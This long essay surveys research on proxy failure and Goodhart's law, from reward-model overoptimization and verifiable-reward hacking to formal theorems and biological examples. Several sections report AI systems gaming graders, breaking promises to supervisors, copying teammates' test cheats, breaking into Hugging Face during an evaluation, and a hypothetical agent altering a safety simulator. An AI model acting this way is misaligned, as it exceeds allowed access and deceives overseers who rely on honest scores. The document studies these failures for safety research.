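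In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect to see the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, in which the language model deliberately manipulates the proxy, because their models were not capable enough. They warned that their scaling curves might break down once models were capable of such manipulation.

A gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. The gold model and the proxies were all built from GPT-3 models, so they may have shared errors that people would have noticed. The experiment also treats the gold model's choices as correct by definition, whereas people sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. In an earlier project, a robot hand trained with human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. The curves show what happens when a proxy departs from its labels, but they don't include the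 effect of any gap between the labels and what people want.

The same pattern appears in methods that adjust the language model directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

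### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL distance, the greatest gain anyone can achieve is roughly proportional to

√min(*K*, log *M*)

The derivation treats the quality of each answer as a random draw from a bell curve. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* different answers and provides no information about the rest. The most anyone can do with the comparisons is pick the best of those 2*M* answers, and the expected quality of the best draw from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

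According to the formula, the distance should grow in line with log *M*. A smaller distance wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks optimising for the proxy's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies increasing the distance by only about 0.7 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and scored up to 8,192 answers per question. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

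The experiment rules out much faster growth, such as a gain proportional to *M* or √*M*. It distinguishes less clearly between √log *M* and log *M*, which fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. The trend held when about a third of the labels were wrong, but the gold standard was again a model, and nobody has yet tested the rule with human preferences.

### Reward hacking without a learned reward model

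Much current training uses no learned reward model. In coding and mathematics, a program can often check the answer, for instance by running tests on the code. Such a check is still a proxy, because code can pass the tests without doing what its user needs. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

The best-known case is a boat-racing game in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from 2016. The designers wanted the AI player to win races, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The player learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets over and over.

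In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately produced a similar failure in Qwen3-8B, a modern reasoning model. They trained it on yes-or-no legal questions but scored only how lawyerly its answers looked, by counting citations, legal jargon and words. The average score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%.

Most of this drop came from missing answers. Before training, the model gave a clear yes or no to 90% of the questions, and afterwards to only 11%. The score rewarded length, but the researchers had capped each response at 256 tokens, so longer responses were cut off before they reached an answer. A higher cap might have let some of them reach one. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, but it gave only about 35 answers, too few to show whether its legal reasoning had changed.

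Both are clear cases of proxy failure. In each, training made high-scoring behaviour more common, much as peahens' choices made large tails more common among peacocks. This can happen without the system knowing that it is being scored.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A capable language model can also work out that something is probably scoring it and aim for a high score. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Alex Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) that a system can do either without the other. The table adapts his examples.

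| | Reasons about what will score well | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Earns a high score in an unintended way | Cheats on a coding test because it expects the cheat to pass | The boat that drives in circles |
| Does what the designers intended | Solves the task honestly because it expects the grader to catch a cheat | Solves the task without considering the score |

The honest reward-seeker is the hardest to detect, because it behaves just like a model that simply does the task unless the grader is absent or makes mistakes.

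In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether a model sides with its grader or its users. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the automated grader preferred a certain coding style and that users preferred the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code. If each copy used the style it had learned the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader.

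The researchers needed the opposing preferences because a model that has learned only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. They put the preferences in training documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

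They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and leadership. Its choices between users and leadership changed much less.

In another experiment, the model had to promise its supervisor not to use a particular tool, but could not finish its coding task without it. This time, the documents described a grader that rewarded either honesty or finishing the task, and an OpenAI leadership that preferred the other.

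| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader valued honesty. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, had similar results.

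This is much stronger evidence that a model represents its grader than a high rate of cheating would be. But the increase over training was clear on some coding tasks and small or uncertain on others, and these versions of o3 were not the ones OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Meinke's view that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking may be right for the largest companies' models, but it does not seem to hold for every model trained this way.

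Training a model to cheat also appears to make it more of a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that other researchers had trained to hack their rewards. In the original gpt-oss-120b, reversing the grader's preferences shifted how often the model chose a coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour. The shift was 86 points in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15 after such training.

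### Evidence from recent models

Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence from other developers and testers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the sampled episodes where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

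The rates were much higher in tasks designed to bring the behaviour out, where the early and late versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final actions at the grader in 39 to 42%. These percentages describe different things in different settings, so they cannot be combined into a general rate of reward hacking. METR's result shows only that a model cheated, while the other two provide some evidence that models were keeping track of a grader.

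Meinke gives a more serious example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and concluded the following month that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded an attack on Hugging Face. He thinks the agents had learned to pursue high scores in general, which led them to behave in a new way when the situation was new. A habit that training had rewarded directly, like the boat's circling, would be less likely to lead to new behavior of this kind.

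### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

When a model learns a bad habit, developers usually add training tasks in which that habit fails. This works for a trick that depends on a flaw in one kind of task. But it may encourage reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every task.

As a simplified example, suppose a model can solve a task honestly, use a trick that works on only one kind of task, or reason about the grader. At first, for every 10,000 honest attempts, it uses the trick 1,000 times and reasons about the grader once. Each round of training on a task where one of these shortcuts works makes that shortcut 1% more common relative to honest attempts.

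After 1,000 rounds on a single kind of task, both shortcuts have become about 21,000 times more common relative to honest attempts, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader. If the same 1,000 rounds are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick, only 10 rounds reinforce each trick, and it becomes about 10% more common. All 1,000 rounds reinforce reasoning about the grader, and the model ends up doing it about two-thirds of the time.

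*Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model and reaches the same conclusion, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research give a general mathematical account of which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on real training runs. Their account predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

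The prediction depends on reward-seeking being a shortcut that works on every kind of task. Honest problem-solving also works on many kinds of task, and if it scores as well as reward-seeking, the variety of tasks alone gives no reason to expect reward-seeking to displace it. The theory explains why reward-seeking could spread, but developers still have to measure whether it has.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

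Models can also start to cheat without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of which submissions had been accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. The increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, and without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated.

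Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A developer who tested the agents only on their own would have badly underestimated how often they cheated in teams.

Some of these results suggest that the agents were responding to what the system approved. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, though most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them cheated anyway. The record also showed agents code that passed the faulty test, so they may simply have copied a method that worked. The experiments show a proxy failing in every case where an agent cheated, but they provide weaker evidence than the o3 experiments that the agents were modelling a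 grader.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task.

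Cheating also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. An earlier study by Hu and colleagues found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain why Opus 5.5 behaved so well, but the ranking of models may also change with the setting.

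## When optimising a proxy provably fails

Vaid's experiments and the curves that Gao and colleagues measured show proxies failing in particular settings. Other researchers have looked for general conditions under which a proxy must fail. Their results range from the mildest, which assume only random error in the proxy, to the most alarming, which assume an optimiser of almost unlimited skill.

### Random error

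Suppose an employer tests job applicants, and each score is the applicant's true ability plus an independent error. Ability and error both follow bell curves centred on zero, with the same variance. An applicant who scores 4 then has an expected ability of 2, because on average half of a high score is luck. More generally,

expected ability = score × *V* / (*V* + *W*)

where *V* is the variance of ability and *W* is the variance of the error.

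An employer who expects an ability of 4 will be disappointed. But an applicant who scores 6 has an expected ability of 3, so hiring the highest scorer still makes sense. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and in this form it does no harm. An employer who knows the two variances can halve every score to get an unbiased forecast, which doesn't change who gets the job.

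*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how well the score ranks the applicants who are selected. If the error is normally distributed, the correlation between score and ability among selected applicants tends to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the correlation is 0.99 among all applicants, the score remains a useful guide until the employer is picking roughly one applicant in 50 billion.

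### Errors with heavy tails

This result depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors almost impossible. Many real quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails. Extreme values are still rare, but their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the values get larger.

Suppose half the applicants can do the job (ability 1) and half cannot (ability 0). The table shows the share of able applicants among those who pass, for three kinds of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1. The exponential error exceeds *x* with probability *e*⁻ˣ. The power-law error is always at least 1 and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³.

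| Pass mark | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |

An able applicant needs an error above 10 to score above 11, and an unable one needs an error above 11. With normal error, errors above 11 are so much rarer than errors above 10 that almost everyone who passes is able. With power-law error, one applicant in 1,000 has an error above 10 and one in 1,331 has an error above 11, so the test hardly separates the two groups.

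El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless, as in the exponential column, and strong when it does harm, as in the power-law column. In the strong case, among applicants who pass the mark of 11, the unable ones even score higher on average than the able ones, at 16.5 against 16. Unable applicants needed larger errors to pass, and a power-law error tends to overshoot the required size by more when that size is larger.

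*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of the first and last columns for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value approaches what it would be with no selection as selection gets stricter. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the expected true value without limit.

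A heavy-tailed error does no harm if the true value has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and the true value's tail is heavier, the correlation between the proxy and the true value among the top scorers approaches 1. A publisher who ranks books by rough sales estimates may be in this position, because a few bestsellers outsell the rest by more than any plausible error in the estimates.

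El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on selection. If the proxy and the true objective have a correlation of 0.9, one should select no fewer than about the top half, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This is too pessimistic as general advice because it comes from a case in which the true value has a ceiling and the error has a power-law tail. In another of their examples, the true value also has a power-law tail, though a thinner one than the error's. There, the rule would stop selection at the top one in 256 options, but the harm begins only at about one in four million.

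### A safeguard that heavy tails defeat

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalise its KL divergence from the original model. They hope that the reward model's errors will stay small if the answers stay familiar. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely. If the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original.

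With the power-law error, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such answers one time in a hundred raises its average reward by at least 10 points, at a divergence of only about 0.15 nats. A model can get the same 10 points by giving answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000, at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all of its answers are the same as before, so their true value hardly changes.

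Kwa and colleagues then tested whether the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of text looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to interpret. A search for strings that the larger model scored unusually highly also found little that a language model could exploit. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would move a language model about 13 nats from its original distribution and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points.

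Gao and colleagues found that optimising a reward model clearly lowered their gold score, which should never happen if these light tails were all that mattered. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the true value, although they also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the open ones.

### Errors that depend on the true value

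Kwa and colleagues give an example in which optimising a proxy fails because its error depends on quality, even though neither quality nor error has heavy tails. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores an answer exactly if its quality is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but an answer that scores above 10 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a huge error, because answers whose quality is above 10 are far rarer. However high the score required for selection, the expected quality of the selected answers stays at or below about 1.

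El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case. In it, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the true value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the selected options increasingly come from the worst ones, and their expected true value falls without limit. Checking only the error's mean and variance would not reveal the problem.

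El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users' tastes drift towards whatever it shows them. The designer underestimates this drift and so misjudges how satisfied users will be, but the designer's estimate still had a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction. Of 100,000 versions of the system, the best scored 56,539 for actual satisfaction, while the one the designer rated highest scored 986. They do not regard this as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it does show that the option that scores highest on a proxy can be far from the best, even when the proxy correlates strongly with the goal.

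*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without the independence assumption. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues from such results that the strong form is the plausible default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The first claim goes beyond the theorems, which show what follows from each kind of error but not how common each kind is. The second is easier to defend, because the breaking point depends on rare errors, and a sample of ordinary answers contains hardly any of them. Gao and colleagues could predict the decline in their experiment only because they had a gold score to fit their formula to.

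### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any random error, if it leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, and assumes that people want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of them.

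They proved that if the optimiser settles on a state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the optimiser would not yet have settled. The teacher in Holmström and Milgrom's model stops well short of this minimum because she also enjoys teaching the untested material, a reason that an optimiser with only the proxy lacks.

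Neth gives a small example. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, neither of which can be negative, and suppose people care about *x* + *y*. Resources allow any combination with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose someone who can measure only happiness starts with both at 3 and maximises *x*. The table shows one possible route, which uses up spare resources before sacrificing any beauty.

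| Stage | Happiness (*x*) | Beauty (*y*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty reduced to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Beauty reduced to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Maximum happiness | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The total rises at first and then falls well below where it began. The trades also get steadily worse, until the last 0.08 of happiness requires giving up one unit of beauty.

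If both features start lower, at 2, the optimiser ends in the same place, but maximising the proxy now raises the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Stopping earlier, when happiness was 4 and beauty was still 2, would have given a total of 6.

### When is leaving something out harmful?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition, called compactness, to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. It requires that, for any level of utility, the states that reach that level within the available resources form a set that includes its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that either exceeds the available resources or falls below that level of utility.

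They proved that if compactness holds, maximising an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. The optimiser will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, provided that some feature the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. They also proved the converse, that without compactness this guarantee fails for at least some proxies. Compactness tends to hold when features bring diminishing returns or get harder to increase.

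One of the paper's examples is a content platform whose goals are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its proxy includes only the first two. Overall utility is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts with 1 for each of the first two and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and the total falls to 14.1.

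Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm. The example with happiness and beauty satisfies compactness, yet maximising happiness improves matters for anyone who starts with 2 of each, because beauty cannot fall below zero. The theorem guarantees harm only if such minimum values are low enough, which compactness doesn't ensure.

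The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If nothing can be worse than −100, every state that resources allow has a utility of at least −100. The set of those states has no lower bound, since compactness ignores the floors, so the condition fails. But a limit on how bad things can get does not prevent the harm. Neth maps *x* + *y* onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how states rank, and the optimiser still gives up all the beauty.

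He proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor in every state that is best for people. An optimiser that drives every unmentioned feature to its floor therefore misses the best state. The condition holds in the example, where the best state has 3.32 of beauty. But an optimiser can miss the best state and still improve on where it started, as it did from the poorer start.

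Actual Balance is a stronger condition, requiring that the proxy omit some feature that is above its floor today and whose complete loss would make any possible state worse than today's. When it holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they started. No state without beauty has a total above 4.25, so the condition holds if people start with 3 of each feature, a total of 6, but fails if they start with 2 of each, a total of 4.

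Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If losing all the beauty would be worse than the present, the earlier theorem is enough to show that maximising happiness ends badly. The condition is useful as a practical test, because anyone who plans to maximise a proxy can name the most important thing it leaves out and ask whether any gain could make up for losing all of it. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications and ignores how significant they are. No number of insignificant papers would make up for losing all significance, so the department should expect to end up worse off.

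He also measures the loss from using a proxy. In the example, maximising happiness ends 2.39 below the best possible total. The proxy is the worse choice if finding out what people really value and maximising it directly would reduce the total by less than that. Compared with the present, maximising happiness loses 1.75 from the better start and gains 0.25 from the poorer one.

### When a proxy can never mislead

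Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for a guarantee that optimising a proxy is safe. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another could raise the proxy and lower the true reward, and "unhackable" if no such switch exists.

In the example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers in the table are the rewards for cleaning each room, in that order.

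| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | A switch that misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | From bedroom and kitchen to attic only |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | From kitchen only to attic and bedroom |

In the last row, the switch raises the proxy from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 3 to 2.5. Leaving out a room or ignoring differences between rooms can therefore be safe, but small changes in the numbers can make it unsafe.

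Even the safe pairs become unsafe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, the proxy ignores only the kitchen. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing averages 0.1 on both. The second robot scores higher on the proxy, although it does a tenth of the useful work.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is available, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one treats all policies as equally good. Expected reward depends linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so any reward that favours some policies over others has a single uphill direction, as a tilted board does. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small change in policy raises one and lowers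 the other.

Restricting the policies to those that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, because small steps between them are still possible. A finite list of policies does not allow such steps. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, and for any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

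The standard is very strict, as they acknowledge, and a hackable proxy may never cause any trouble. The satisfaction survey with slightly wrong weights would count as hackable, although maximising it hardly lowered wellbeing. The definition also counts behaviour that the optimiser is unlikely to find. For example, a dishwashing robot would be scored down for solving climate change and leaving the dishes dirty, even though this would do more good.

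Laidlaw and colleagues use a less demanding definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This test is close to Neth's comparison with the present, and it usually answers the developer's question.

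A very small error can be enough by that test. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that reward reaching a stepping stone as well as the goal itself. Suppose an agent earns 100 for opening a vault but must then wait about 100 steps before it can try again, so it averages about 1 a step. The agent needs a key to open the vault, so a designer adds a reward of 5 for each step it holds the key, which is only a twentieth of the reward for opening the vault. The agent now gets the most proxy reward by holding the key forever and never opening the vault.

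### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a proxy safe for an extremely capable agent. They consider objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them.

They define a catastrophe as an outcome whose value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of two example outcomes. In the first, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen objective might use its skill to rearrange the world to suit that objective, which would probably be terrible.

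They proved that a proxy can keep the agent's expected performance above the threshold only if it contains at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))]

Here *v* is the safety threshold, and *q* is a small number slightly above the value the agent would produce by pursuing an unrelated objective. Given the uncertainty about its environment, a capable agent has some chance of being able to bring about each individual outcome, and *a* is the largest of these chances.

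The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/*a* arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. If an agent could bring about only one outcome in a million, the designer would need a contingency plan covering about a million safe outcomes to be reasonably sure that the agent could reach one of them.

If *v* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. With *a* at one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer than this, as Marklund and colleagues think they are. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and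 the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

They also describe how such an agent could go wrong. Its objective penalises power cuts and rewards code that passes simulated safety tests. Most cuts happen because protective systems shut down equipment when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent raises the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid has fewer cuts but is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could rule out either trick after thinking of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

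The weakest assumption is that each outcome's value is independent of the others'. Real preferences are much more regular, since anyone who dislikes a blackout in one town will dislike one in the next town too. Marklund and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to clusters of equally good outcomes. The same formula applies, but *a* becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable cluster. They argue that this chance could still be tiny, because similar outcomes may tend to be possible or impossible together.

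That argument is plausible for narrow clusters but not for broad ones. An agent could almost always reach a cluster as broad as "the grid runs much as it did last year". If all the outcomes in it were about equally good, *a* would be close to 1 and the theorem would require only a few bits. The theorem therefore shows that a safe objective needs an enormous amount of information if human preferences are fragmented enough, but it does not show that human preferences are that fragmented.

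Marklund and colleagues proved a more encouraging result about weaker agents, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the agent by penalising it for moving away from harmless, uninformed behaviour, as developers do when training language models. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy within that limit that the agent can optimise to do better than the uninformed behaviour, provided that the optimisation pressure is low enough. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies could turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right proxy or the right amount of pressure, and the improvement may be very small.

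### Fixed proxies, strong optimisers and the long run

The harshest of these conclusions depend on keeping the same proxy throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the outcome changes if people can keep replacing it. At each stage, people choose a proxy covering the two features where extra resources would do the most good and the least, and the optimiser leaves all the others unchanged. Resources then move to where they do more good, and under some further assumptions the process converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and how much it matters, in which case they hardly need a proxy. Marklund and colleagues' bound also applies to a fixed objective, which the designer sets before the agent learns about its environment. They expect better results from an agent that keeps learning what people want.

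Most of the theorems also describe an optimiser that reaches or keeps approaching the maximum, whereas real training usually stops much earlier. Kwa and colleagues point out that their low-divergence, high-reward models are only one family of solutions. Training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and the true value might rise as well.

The results about omitted features also don't establish how soon a proxy will fail. Neth notes that working this out requires further assumptions about how the optimiser moves. In his example, one optimiser might give up beauty at the first step, while another might use up the spare resources first and do good for years.

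None of these models includes people who change their behaviour because of the number, and Neth lists strategic interaction among his model's omissions. The theorems therefore do not cover the Chinese officials who invented output figures or the British banks that moved lending out of £M3. Hennessy and Goodhart's model of people who alter their data comes closer to those cases.

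## Whether divergence is a defect or to be expected

When a metric stops tracking its goal, people who rely on it can look for a better one or assume that the next one will fail too. Some researchers think any system that rewards a proxy tends to make the proxy diverge from the goal, so people should plan for this from the start. Others attribute most failures to careless design or bad management.

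### The case for expecting it

John and colleagues argue that proxy failure is an inherent risk wherever anything pursues a goal through a proxy, including in brains and ecosystems. They describe every case as one in which a "regulator" with a goal rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator, the residents were the agents and the rat tails were the proxy.

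A regulator usually can't use the goal itself as the measure. Officials in Hanoi could not keep a running count of rats, and even with a perfect count they would not have known which residents to pay. Regulators also can't foresee everything that agents might do, and the need to rank many options consistently pushes them towards a single scale.

On this account, a proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when it has consequences for the agents and can be raised in ways that do little for the goal. Agents then look for the easiest way to raise the proxy, or natural selection produces the same result without any deliberate search.

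Newborn marsupials are an example of how a proxy can diverge from what it tracks. One researcher watched 18 newborn opossums reach their mother's pouch, where they competed for 13 teats. Speed in reaching a teat is a rough proxy for health, so the race tends to select healthy offspring. But a newborn with strong forearms can beat a healthier rival, and marsupials have evolved exceptionally strong forearms at birth.

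Another example is early pregnancy in primates, where a hormone from the mother once signaled that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone of their own that mimics it. Those that produced more were more likely to survive, mothers' bodies came to require more, and embryos now produce enormous amounts. John and colleagues call this kind of escalation a "proxy treadmill" and also see it in university grades. When Princeton tried to stop grade inflation on its own, other universities didn't follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it abandoned the attempt.

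Addiction is their most original example. The brain uses bursts of dopamine as a rough signal of how valuable an action is. Many drugs raise dopamine directly, which distorts the signal without any intent to cheat. The brain then overvalues taking the drugs, and the person neglects food, work and friends.

Other pressures can limit how far a proxy diverges from its goal. Sales staff who are paid by the number of calls they make may hang up on promising customers to fit in more calls. A company that loses enough sales this way has to change the rule or go bankrupt. Similarly, a peacock whose tail is too heavy does not survive. John and colleagues expect failures to last longest where nothing penalises the regulator for using a bad proxy, as in some public institutions.

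### Whose goal?

The journal published 20 commentaries with the paper, and several disputed its use of the word "goal". The biologist Peter Nonacs argued that a peahen's real goal is successful offspring. If peahens prefer large tails, a mate with a large tail gives her sons who will attract mates, so the proxy still works. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu observed that addiction is a success for the dopamine system, and he wanted to replace talk of goals and agents with the language of control engineering. Jonathan Bartlett objected that the paper gives no method for identifying a system's goal, which leaves researchers free to choose one that suits their argument.

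John and colleagues reply that no system has a single correct goal, so whether a proxy has failed depends on whom one names as the regulator and what one takes the goal to be. Their example is aspartame, an artificial sweetener about 200 times as sweet as sugar. Sweetness evolved as a proxy for energy, but aspartame makes food taste sweet while adding almost no energy. That is a failure if the goal is to find calories, but a success for someone on a diet.

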